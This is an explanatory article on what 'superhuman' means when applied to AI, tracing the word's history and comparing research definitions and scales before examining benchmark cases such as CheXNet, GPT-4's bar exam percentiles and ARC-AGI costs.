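# What "superhuman" means in AI, and how to measure AI against people

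## What does "superhuman" mean in everyday speech, and what changes when it is applied to machines?

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "superhuman" describes a system that does something better than people do. Researchers use the word for programs that win at board games, and forecasters use it for hypothetical machines that would outperform humanity at nearly everything. The word alone leaves unclear which humans a system beats, by how much and under what conditions. This is partly because people used it for centuries to describe gods, heroes and remarkable human beings, without needing to measure anything.

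### From angels to athletes

Merriam-Webster lists two senses of *superhuman*. One is "being above the human", with "divine" as a synonym. The other is "exceeding normal human power, size, or capability", as in a superhuman effort. The dictionary dates the first known use to 1599, in the religious sense. Oxford University Press's blog quotes what is probably the source of that date, a passage about women and their "super humane and angelicall natures". If so, the word was first used to compliment people in religious language.

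By the nineteenth century the exaggeration was routine, and Walter Scott wrote of "superhuman yells" in 1822. "Super-man" became popular late in the century, when, according to OUPblog, ideas of destiny and evolution replaced the idea of divinity. The psychologist Granville Stanley Hall wrote in 1894 of a "cosmic, super-man" of the future, alluding to Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, and George Bernard Shaw's 1903 play *Man and Superman* spread the term. Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster first used the name Superman in a 1933 fanzine, and their hero reached *Action Comics* in 1938. He has powers that no person has to any degree, such as flight and X-ray vision.

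Most everyday uses are looser than that. In February 2026, rescuers hailed a 13-year-old boy as "superhuman" after he swam for four hours through choppy water off Western Australia to get help for his family, according to a news report quoted on Dictionary.com's *superhuman* page. Merriam-Webster's *Definition of superhuman* page quotes a line about a hockey player that the *New York Times* printed a month later: "Celebrini, the guy is superhuman".

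Neither description can be literally true. The boy is human, so his four-hour swim was within human power. Everyone understands the word as praise for doing far more than anyone would expect of a 13-year-old. Nobody asks how many hours a swim must last to be superhuman rather than heroic, because the answer would make no practical difference.

When "superhuman" describes a machine, it can be meant literally, because a program is not a human being and can do better than every human. The word is then a factual claim rather than a compliment, and whether the claim is true depends on details of the comparison that don't matter in a compliment.

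### The comparison that speakers leave out

Linguists have studied the same problem in words like "tall" and "big", whose meaning depends on the comparison group. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019), a paper on whether AI models can learn such adjectives from pictures, gives the example of Phobos, which is a big moon of Mars but a small celestial body of the Solar System. When a speaker doesn't name the group, the listener has to guess it. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a guide to mathematical models of how people interpret speech, treats this as inference: someone who hears that a person is "tall" must work out whether the speaker means tall for a basketball player or tall for people in general.

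Whether a system is "superhuman" depends on the comparison group, the people it is compared with. That group could be typical adults, typical professionals, or the best living performer, and the word "superhuman" doesn't specify which. The choice matters because people differ enormously at almost any skill. A program that plays chess like a strong club player, for example, beats nearly everyone on Earth but loses to grandmasters.

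Philosophers call a term vague to the extent that it has borderline cases. Naming the comparison group makes a term clearer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry points out that borderline cases remain. For example, some people are borderline tall even for an eighteenth-century French man. Similarly, a program that wins 51 of 100 games against the world champion is a borderline case of "better than the world champion", as is one that wins the fast games but loses the slow ones.

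Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, describes words like "tall" as having an open threshold. "Tall" means "taller than *t*" but leaves *t* unset, whereas "taller than 173 cm" gives a number. "Superhuman" works the same way. Calling an AI system superhuman at a task means that *a* − *h* > *t*, where *a* is the system's score and *h* is the comparison group's score. A speaker who says only "superhuman" has stated neither the group nor *t*.

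Sometimes there is no single score to compare. Égré notes that "intelligent" leaves open which qualities matter and how to combine them into one measure. "Superhuman at Go" avoids this problem because the rules of Go determine who wins. But two people who agree on every test result could still disagree about whether a system has "superhuman intelligence."

The word "superhuman" is still informative. On Égré's account, someone who learns that a person is tall shifts their expectations towards greater heights without ruling any height out. Similarly, a reader who sees "superhuman" in a headline can reasonably expect a better system than they did before, but cannot infer that it beats a specialist.

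### From ultraintelligent machines to board games

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave an early and influential definition of a machine beyond human ability. The definition does not use the word "superhuman", but describes a machine that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...". This standard is demanding and fairly explicit. It compares the machine with the cleverest person and covers every intellectual activity, though it does not quantify "far".

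Good, a statistician, set the bar so high because designing machines is an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". A machine that surpassed people at everything except engineering would not start one. Chalmers's *The Singularity* traces the basic argument to Good's paper.

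In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) made "superhuman" the central word. The essay opens with a prediction: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Vinge would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Besides computers, the essay considers networks that "wake up", people closely coupled to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

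Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind different in kind. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong version would be like. As an analogy, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Speed can be measured, but Vinge gave no test for strong superhumanity.

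The same essay mentions that chess programs already played "better than almost all humans" and treats them as possible partners for human players. These programs were far from what Vinge meant by superhuman intelligence.

Four years later, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's chess computer of that name beat world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, the first match win by a computer over a reigning champion under standard tournament time controls. The comparison is fully specified because the computer played one opponent, the strongest available by title, over six games with known time limits. The margin was thin. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, and Kasparov had won their previous match 4–2 in February 1996. The result supports the claim that a computer beat the champion in a match. It is weaker evidence that the computer was the better player, and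 no evidence about intellectual activities other than chess.

The word entered the technical literature, in a much narrower sense than Vinge's, with Go, a board game that computers took longer to master. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) reported that a successor, AlphaGo Zero, "achieved superhuman performance" after learning by playing against itself, with no human games to study.

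The evidence offered in that sentence is AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score against another computer program, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that further training took the program past a later version that had defeated Ke Jie, then the world number one. This evidence is strong, since a 100–0 result leaves little doubt about which program was better. Still, it compares AlphaGo Zero with people only indirectly, and a reader who sees only the word "superhuman" would probably imagine a direct comparison.

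By 2017, "superhuman" could describe a mind beyond human understanding or skill at a single game. Several related terms are less flexible because breadth is part of their meaning. "Human-level AI" usually means a system that roughly matches people over a wide range of tasks. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) emphasises that range and means a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, at about their standard or above it. "Superintelligence", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it, means an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

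A superintelligence would be superhuman at almost everything, while a superhuman system may be good at only one thing. Deep Blue, for example, could play chess but could not write a letter. Researchers have proposed formal scales that grade systems on both the range of tasks they can do and how well they do them, but people don't follow these scales in everyday speech.

### What the public hears

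Recent uses of "superhuman" in the press range from sales talk to alarm. In February 2026 *Salon* quoted the surveillance company Flock Safety describing its tool as "creating superhuman capabilities" for crime analysts. This is the word's older use as a compliment, applied here to the customer. In September the BBC quoted a speaker who warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" (collected on Thesaurus.com's *superhuman* page). The warning names a skill, which many uses of the word don't, but it does not compare the systems with any particular group of hackers.

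One opinion poll was more careful. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 US adults online between September 29 and October 5. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the results in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

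The questionnaire defined superhuman AI for respondents as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". It gave six examples, including making scientific discoveries far beyond the reach of human researchers and coordinating global shipping better than human-led institutions do. Respondents also read a description of "expert-level AI", which performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks.

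Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or should be developed only after it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. That figure includes 30% who chose "never". For expert-level AI, the combined share was 56%.

These answers concern something very close to Bostrom's superintelligence, as the Future of Life Institute itself notes. In its web summary, the institute says that participants received "a brief description" of the terms, but it does not reproduce that description. Someone who read the headline with AlphaGo Zero in mind would wrongly conclude that nearly two thirds of Americans have reservations about AI that is superhuman only at a game such as Go.

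Along with the definition, respondents read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks" while proponents expect "enormous benefits". These statements may have influenced some answers, though it is hard to say in which direction. It is also unclear whether "virtually all" in the definition would cover a system that outperforms every mathematician and programmer but runs a business badly.

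The vocabulary shifted again within days, though the idea was much the same. Nolan (2025) reported in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* that on October 22 signatories of an open letter asked AI companies to halt their pursuit of "superintelligence", and that the institute conducted polling alongside it.

### Turning the word into a test

The poll's description helps people imagine such a system, but they can't use it to check whether a particular system qualifies. That requires an operational definition, which gives a procedure anyone can use to decide whether a term applies. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can divide his weight in kilograms by the square of his height in metres, and count him as obese if the result exceeds 30. People chose the threshold of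 30 rather than discovered it, and the encyclopedia recommends judging such choices by their simplicity, usefulness and fit with existing usage.

Suppose someone wants to know whether an AI system checks contracts better than people do. They collect 100 contracts, plant one error in each, and count how many errors a reader finds in two hours. This test is a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They give the contracts to several groups of people, and each group's score is a human baseline. With invented numbers, the results might look like this.

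| Comparison group | Human baseline | AI system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers (people paid online for small tasks) | 52 | 81 | +29 |
| Practising contract lawyers, on average | 74 | 81 | +7 |
| The best lawyer tested | 90 | 81 | −9 |

All three rows come from one test of one system, and "superhuman" fits two of them. An operational definition would specify in advance which row counts. For example, the system might count as outperforming contract lawyers if it finds more errors than the average of 30 lawyers with five years' practice, who have the same two hours and no outside help. The time limit matters as much as the choice of people. With two days instead of two hours, the average lawyer might well find 85 errors, which would be more than the system found.

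Now suppose that a year later five new systems all score between 97 and 99. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score too high for it to separate them. The last few points may reflect mistakes in the answer key, and the test cannot show whether the systems are slightly or vastly better than the best lawyer. Vinge made a similar point in 1993, when he guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test that existed then.

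A high score can also mislead readers about what the system can do. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, for instance because they leave mismatched dates. Contract lawyers also have to find out what the client wants, which a test with planted errors doesn't measure. A system could find all 100 errors and still give poor advice on a contract with no planted errors. It would be fair to say that the system beat the lawyers at finding planted errors in two hours, but not that it is a superhuman lawyer.

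## How have researchers defined the word?

Researchers have defined "superhuman" in conflicting ways, so a system can meet one definition but not another. They disagree about which people to compare AI with, how big its lead has to be, how many tasks the lead has to cover, and whether speed and cost count.

*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) calls "super-human performance" a vague term with four possible readings. It could mean doing a task better than the average person, the average human expert, any human, or all of humanity working together. The system in the invented contract-checking test beat the average lawyer but not the best one. If the lawyers pooled their lists, they would catch every error that any of them had spotted, and the system would probably fall further behind.

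Burden cares most about the comparison with all of humanity, because no human can check the answers of a system at that level, or checking them takes too many resources. Performance is easier to check in Go than in reading mammograms for breast cancer, where experts have to prepare the test data. If a system outdid all of those experts, there might be no reliable answer key.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines the collective standard more exactly, as the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size. Its score can't be measured because nobody can assemble such a group.

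### Scales for a single task

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* is a page from a website about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It ranks an AI system's ability in one domain relative to the people who program or operate it, and illustrates most of the levels with the history of computer chess:

- **Strictly infrahuman:** the AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do (chess programs in 1966, against a master).
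- **Infrahuman:** the AI is weaker overall but sometimes finds a surprising move (1986).
- **Par-human:** the AI wins some and loses some (a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur).
- **High-human:** the AI performs as well as exceptionally competent people (just before 1996).
- **Superhuman:** "The AI always wins" (2006).
- **Efficient:** human advice no longer improves the AI's choices (around 2016).
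- **Strongly superhuman:** the AI is far beyond people, either because the task leaves enormous room above human ability, as a race at arithmetic does, or because people don't understand how it wins.
- **Optimal:** perfect performance (checkers in 2007).

Arbital defined these levels to mark when particular safety problems begin. For example, once an AI is par-human, people can no longer count on winning a contest against it.

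The "efficient" level is the most original part of the scale because it depends on whether a person and a machine together do better than the machine alone. Arbital points out that an AI could be strongly superhuman without being efficient. Its play might generally astonish masters but still include an occasional move that any master could see was wrong.

Read literally, the definition of "superhuman" would exclude a program that drew one game in a thousand, because it would not "always" win. The comparison group is also inconsistent, since the definition refers to the AI's operators while the chess examples refer to masters and a strong amateur.

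Arbital also lists the categories of a simpler scale, which compares the system with all humans. "Super-human" means better than all humans, "high-human" better than most, "par-human" similar to most and "sub-human" worse than most. "Optimal" again means nothing could do better. A chess program that always beat its three programmers would be superhuman by Arbital's wording, but might be only par-human on the simpler scale.

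One of the most cited scales comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper that people usually call "Levels of AGI". It grades systems on performance and on generality. Above a Level 0 for things that aren't AI, there are five levels of performance:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
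| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

The percentiles count only people who have the skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

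Each level has a narrow version, for a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a general version, for a wide range of non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues rate the chess engine Stockfish as narrow superhuman, along with AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino-acid sequence. They place Deep Blue and AlphaGo one level lower, at Exceptional, although both beat champions. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate, but Deep Blue's makes sense because it lost one of its six games against Kasparov in 1997.

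A general system at Level 5 would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a concept similar to Bostrom's superintelligence. Morris and colleagues add that such a system might have abilities that people lack, such as communicating with animals. A system that had any success at such a task would outperform every human.

People misquote this scale even though it uses numbers. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) gives the superhuman threshold as ">100%" of people, which is impossible, and names AlphaGo as an example. It also leaves out the restriction to skilled adults, which matters because someone who has just learned the rules of Go already plays better than most people in the world.

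### Definitions that cover nearly everything

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls a set of AI systems superhuman if together they reach human level on virtually all tasks and "substantially surpass human-level performance on some tasks". A collection of specialised programs would therefore count. This standard is much lower than the one in the 2025 opinion poll, which required AI to outperform people at virtually every cognitive task.

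AI Impacts sets a high bar for "human level". Systems have to match the most proficient person at each task. No single person meets that standard, since nobody can do every job as well as the people who specialise in it. The systems also have to do each task at a comparable cost, which AI Impacts takes to be the labour of the one person who would do it, not the expense of maintaining the whole human race.

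*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) uses the word differently. It makes "Superhuman AGI" the middle of three levels, which an AI reaches when it fully replaces people in real-world tasks, without human intervention. A system that did every office job at an ordinary professional standard would seem to qualify, though it would be only Competent on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

*Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) gives the most mathematical definition. It covers two-player games in which both players can see every move, whether or not one player's gain is the other's loss. An AI and a representative human play a repeated contest, swapping roles each time so that neither keeps an advantage such as playing white in chess. The AI outperforms the human if its expected payoff is higher than the human's however many times they repeat the contest.

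A superhuman artificial general intelligence must then meet three conditions:

1. It outperforms the human in at least one game.
2. The human does not outperform it in any game.
3. In every game, experts judge its strategy to be no worse than average among human players.

Ismail includes the experts because winning is not the only thing that matters in many games, and admits that this makes the definition partly subjective.

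The paper then proves that no such AI can exist if the human may read its source code, always picks the best reply, and has a mind that the AI cannot copy or predict. The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The total payoff grows each time someone continues, but each player would like to stop just before the other does. A player who expects perfect rationality and reasons backwards from the last move should stop immediately. In experiments with long versions of the game, people overwhelmingly continue and earn more.

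The AI cannot meet both the second and third conditions. If it stops at once with a probability above 0.75, it earns so little that experts would rate it below average. If it continues more often, the human can see from its code when it is likely to stop, choose the best reply, and earn more than the AI.

The proof is valid, but it relies mostly on the advantages it gives the human, who knows the AI's strategy and always finds the best reply to it. On the same terms, even Stockfish, which beats every living player, would not outperform the human at chess, because a player with those advantages would at least break even over games played with both colours.

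### As good as the best, but faster and cheaper

The definitions that forecasters have argued about most come from *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario about how AI might develop. Its supporting documents include speed and cost in their definitions. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a "superhuman coder" as a system that an AI company could run on 5% of its computing budget, with 30 times as many copies as the company has research engineers. Each copy would complete the coding tasks involved in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include carrying out experiments but not deciding which ones to run.

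For a company with 200 research engineers, that means 6,000 copies. A task that takes the best engineer 30 hours would take a copy one hour. Together, the copies would do as much coding as 180,000 engineers of that skill.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) applies the same multipliers to a "superhuman AI researcher", which does the whole job of the best human AI researcher. For the paper's later milestones, including ASI, the AI must also do better work than the best human, by twice the margin between that person and the median professional.

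A superhuman coder, by contrast, can qualify by writing code only as good as the best engineer's, as long as it does so quickly and cheaply. A system that wrote better code than anyone alive but took a week over each task would not qualify. Most readers would expect the word to mean nearly the reverse, but this definition suits the forecasters' purpose of estimating how much AI would speed up AI research.

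The threshold also depends on the company, so the same system could qualify at one with a large computing budget but not at one with a small budget. A company that dismissed half its engineers would need only half as many copies. The two documents also use different headcounts, since Lifland and Jurkovic multiply the number of research engineers while Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply the number of researchers.

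AI Futures (2025), the group's December update to its forecasting model, replaces the superhuman coder milestone with "Automated Coder", meaning full automation of coding, which is a somewhat weaker requirement. The update also describes ASI as much better than the best humans at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, whereas the April version used "every".

### The definitions side by side

| Definition | Comparison group | Required margin | Breadth | Limits on time and cost | Test procedure |
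|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden's four readings | Average person, average expert, any human, or humanity together | Better, by an unstated amount | One task | None | None |
| Arbital, "superhuman" | The AI's programmers or operators (chess players in the examples) | Always wins | One domain | None | None |
| Simpler five-class scale, "super-human" | All humans | Better, by an unstated amount | One task | None | None |
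| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 narrow | All humans | Better than 100% of them | One task or a clearly scoped set | None | None |
| Morris and colleagues, Level 5 general (ASI) | All humans | Better than 100% of them | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | None | None, only advice on designing one |
| AI Impacts, "superhuman AI" | The most proficient person at each task | Equal on virtually all tasks, substantially better on some | Virtually all tasks | Cost of one person's labour per task | None |
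| Ismail, "outperforms" | A representative human | Higher expected payoff, by any amount | One two-player game | None | Repeated contest with swapped roles |
| Ismail, "superhuman AGI" | A representative human, plus a population of players | Ahead in at least one game, behind in none, never below average | Every game in the class | Finite computing power, up to the largest supercomputer | Repeated contests plus expert judgement |
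| Lifland and Jurkovic, "superhuman coder" | The company's best engineer | Equal work at 30 times the speed | Coding for AI research | 30 copies per research engineer on 5% of computing budget | None |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, "superhuman AI researcher" | The best human AI researcher | Equal work at 30 times the speed | All of AI research | 30 copies per researcher on 5% of computing budget | None |

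### Two cases: noughts and crosses, and chess

Two people who play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) correctly always draw. A program that never makes a mistake is optimal but not superhuman, because people can learn to play just as well with a little practice. Arbital uses the game to make this point. Under the other definitions that compare a system with the best humans, the program is not superhuman either. Level 5 requires a system to outperform everyone, which the program does not do, and its expected payoff against a careful person is equal to that person's, not higher.

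The weakest of Burden's readings could give a different answer, because a perfect program is better than the average person if that person sometimes blunders. Speed also complicates the case. AI Impacts notes that people play the game perfectly but that a machine could still play it much faster or more cheaply. It seems clearest to treat a race to complete perfect games as a separate task, where the program would be superhuman by a huge margin.

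A modern chess engine is superhuman by every definition in the table that applies to a single task like chess. Morris and colleagues list Stockfish at Level 5, and Arbital dates superhuman chess to 2006. Ismail observes that people now widely accept the top engines as superhuman, though this was not always so.

The only real doubt is whether Stockfish would beat humanity as a whole, since the world's grandmasters have not played it as one ideal team. If human advice stopped improving engines' play around 2016, as Arbital suggests, a committee of grandmasters without an engine would probably lose to an engine. This evidence is indirect, however, and Arbital's support for the date is thin. The page includes a request for a citation.

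Stockfish still fails the requirements of AI Impacts and of ASI immediately, because it can only play chess.

Burden also describes a harder case, a hypothetical chess program that defeats the world champion but loses to an amateur. Arbital's definition excludes this program because it does not "always win". The program may or may not meet Morris and colleagues' standard, "outperforms 100% of humans", because they do not specify whether that means a better overall record or a winning record against each person.

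### Which definitions can settle a case?

Ismail's definition of "outperforms" comes closest to being operational, because it describes a contest and a way of scoring it. Testers would still have to choose the human and the number of games. Ismail suggests that 20 repetitions may be enough for chess and that backgammon needs more. Any finite match only estimates the expected payoff. The definition of superhuman AGI is much harder to turn into a test, because nobody can play every game in the class or find experts in all of them.

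Arbital's scale and the simpler one work reasonably well for board games, where the rules define the scoring. To use either scale for translation or medical diagnosis, someone would first have to design a contest and decide how to score it.

The high percentiles in Levels of AGI are hard to establish by testing a system against a random sample of people. A system that was better than only 95% of lawyers would still have about a 21% chance of beating all 30 lawyers in a random sample, because 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21. To show that a system is better than more than 99% of lawyers, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, testers would need it to beat about 300 randomly chosen lawyers without a loss. No random sample can establish that it beats 100%. Anyone who wants to show that a system beats all humans has to seek out the best performers, as IBM did with Kasparov.

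The general levels have a bigger gap. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that they do not propose a benchmark, and they leave open which tasks it should include and whether any should be compulsory. They also hesitate to set a pass mark, such as 90% of tasks. The paper offers a vocabulary for a future test, so nobody can yet use it to show that a general system has reached a given level.

The definition of a superhuman coder is the most misleading, because it does not yet contain a test, though its three precise numbers make it look like an engineering specification. Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote the definition, had to choose a stand-in to forecast when AI would meet it. One stand-in was the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI can complete at a stated success rate. The two differed by a factor of 80 on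 how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Lifland's central estimate was ten years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

The stand-in also changes the comparison group. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* points out that METR's tasks involve "competent" humans, while the definition refers to the best engineer at a leading AI company. A forecast based on those tasks could therefore overstate progress towards superhuman coding.

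### Why "better than humans at most tasks" stays undecided

Many broad claims take the form "this AI exceeds humans at most tasks". OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines whether such definitions could settle a public dispute about whether AGI has arrived.

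The framework grades a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the outcome of a test;
- whether the definition requires breadth across different domains that someone has fixed in advance;
- whether it is explicit about autonomy, for example whether answers to a person's prompts are enough;
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison;
- whether its meaning stays stable over time.

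A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, and who may certify or revise it. Aguilera Briones writes that a definition needs a test, because a system can pass only if it could also fail.

Definitions based on doing better than humans get a partial score for testability and low scores for the other four criteria. Individual test results are easy to measure, but the definitions do not specify which tasks to test, how to combine the results, or what score counts as success. Levels of AGI gets high scores for breadth and for explicitness about autonomy, and partial scores for the rest. OpenAI's charter gets partial scores for all five criteria. It compares AI with human workers but leaves the occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time unclear.

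These gaps can change the verdict on a system. Suppose an AI system beats the average adult on 70 of 100 tasks but does worse on the other 30, which take up 60% of people's working hours. The system passes if it only has to be better at most tasks, but fails if tasks are weighted by working hours or if it has to at least match the average adult on every task. Running the tests again would not help, because everyone agrees on the results. They need to choose a rule, preferably before they see the scores.

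Aguilera Briones applies different definitions of AGI to a stronger claim, that generative AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can hold under a definition based on task performance, if people accept that the chosen tasks are broad enough. It fails under a psychometric definition, which also compares the system with a well-educated adult but requires it to match that person across a full profile of abilities, including long-term memory. It also fails under a definition based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under the economic definition, the claim can't be judged without evidence that AI is replacing workers.

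A supporter of the claim could object that the stricter definitions are too demanding. If a system does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do, requiring it to match that adult's memory as well may seem pedantic. Aguilera Briones accepts that this objection has force, but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, which people should make openly.

The grades deserve some caution because one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring, and no independent scorers have repeated the exercise. The grades are also for systems from 2024 and 2025, and newer systems might pass definitions that those failed. Neither limitation affects the argument about the missing task set and success rule.

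## Better than which people, and under what conditions?

An AI system can beat a stated group of people on strength (the quality of its results) and still lose on effort (the money, time and computing it uses). A translation program that matched the best living translator but needed a week for each page would be strong but very inefficient. Modern chess engines are rated so far above every living player that they are superhuman on any reasonable terms. For most other systems, the answer depends on which people they are compared with and under what conditions, which the word "superhuman" doesn't specify.

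### Three radiologists out of four

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017), in *CheXNet*, described a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They based this on a comparison with four Stanford radiologists on 420 images. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a reader catches most pneumonia cases and raises few false alarms. The program scored 0.435. The radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387.

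CheXNet beat the average radiologist and three of the four individuals, but not the best one. It would presumably also beat nearly everyone on Earth, since very few people can read an X-ray. The gap between CheXNet and the best radiologist is too small to mean much, because the 95% confidence intervals for their scores overlap almost completely (0.387 to 0.481 for CheXNet and 0.390 to 0.492 for the radiologist). CheXNet's lead over the average radiologist is barely statistically significant.

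Those intervals account for chance in which images were chosen, but not in which radiologists were. A program exactly as good as the median radiologist would beat at least three out of four randomly chosen radiologists about 31% of the time (5/16), so this result can't show how CheXNet compares with radiologists in general.

Rajpurkar and colleagues had no independent answer key, so they scored each reader, including the program, against the labels given by all the others. A "better" F1 score therefore means closer agreement with the other readers. A radiologist who spotted a faint pneumonia that everyone else had missed would lose points for it.

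The model and the radiologists all worked from a single frontal image, without the patient's history. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite research suggesting that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses also need a side view. The conditions were equal, but radiologists are trained to use the information that was left out, and the ranking might have been different if it had been included.

### One bar exam score, four percentiles

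When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this was an overestimate. He kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 but recalculated its percentiles against different groups of people.

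The 90th percentile matches a chart for Illinois's February 2019 exam. Most people who take the February exam have already failed the July one, so they are a weak comparison group. Martínez's estimates for that group and three others are below.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers, mostly people resitting | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
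| First-time test takers in July | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time test takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The bottom two rows are less certain than the others because the exam's administrators don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and worked out its centre and width from published averages and pass rates. The summary of the analysis puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile rather than the 45th among people who passed, but 45th fits the other numbers better. Based on those numbers, about 30 in every 100 first-time test takers fail. GPT-4 beats 62 of the 100, including all 30 who fail, so it beats 32 of the 70 who pass, or about 46%.

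The researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress. In their defence, GPT-4 scored well above the usual pass mark of 270, and OpenAI's claim was about test takers, not lawyers. But "top 10%" does not mean "better than nine lawyers in ten". Martínez estimates that GPT-4 did slightly worse than the typical newly qualified lawyer overall, and much worse on the essays, which are closer to a lawyer's daily work.

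The wording of the instructions also affected the score. When Martínez just asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and several worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed the exam, those scores are at the 48th and 82nd percentiles, so the same model was either slightly below the typical new lawyer on this part of the exam or far above, depending on the prompt.

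### What an answer costs

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 87.5% on 100 puzzles from the first version. By score alone, o3 was well ahead of crowdworkers, who had averaged about 64% on evaluation puzzles from the same benchmark.

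To get that score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and produced about 57 million tokens per puzzle. Tokens are the fragments of text that language models process. Early estimates put the cost at about $3,000 a puzzle. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, has since raised its estimate to $4,560, based on the price of a later OpenAI product. The foundation had paid people about $5 a puzzle. With only six attempts at each puzzle, o3 scored 75.7% at a cost of $26 a puzzle.

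If the people who earned $5 were right as often as the crowdworkers, a correct human answer cost about $8. A correct answer from o3 cost about $34 with six attempts and $5,200 with 1,024. So o3 outperformed crowdworkers only with a much larger budget than theirs.

OpenAI confirmed that the o3 model it released in April 2025 was not the o3 model that ARC Prize had tested. The Decoder reported that the released version scored 41% with low compute and 53% with medium compute, both below the crowdworkers' average. It also scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format.

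These results are now out of date. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in this year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%. That is below the 95% that ARC Prize expected from "a smart human" when it was preparing the benchmark, though the 95% was a forecast rather than a measurement.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize (2026) reported at the benchmark's launch in March that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%.

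The 100% human figure is closer to Burden's "any human" standard than to the average person's performance. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that about ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them had to finish it. ARC Prize revised or dropped games that were too hard. In the 25 games with published results, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

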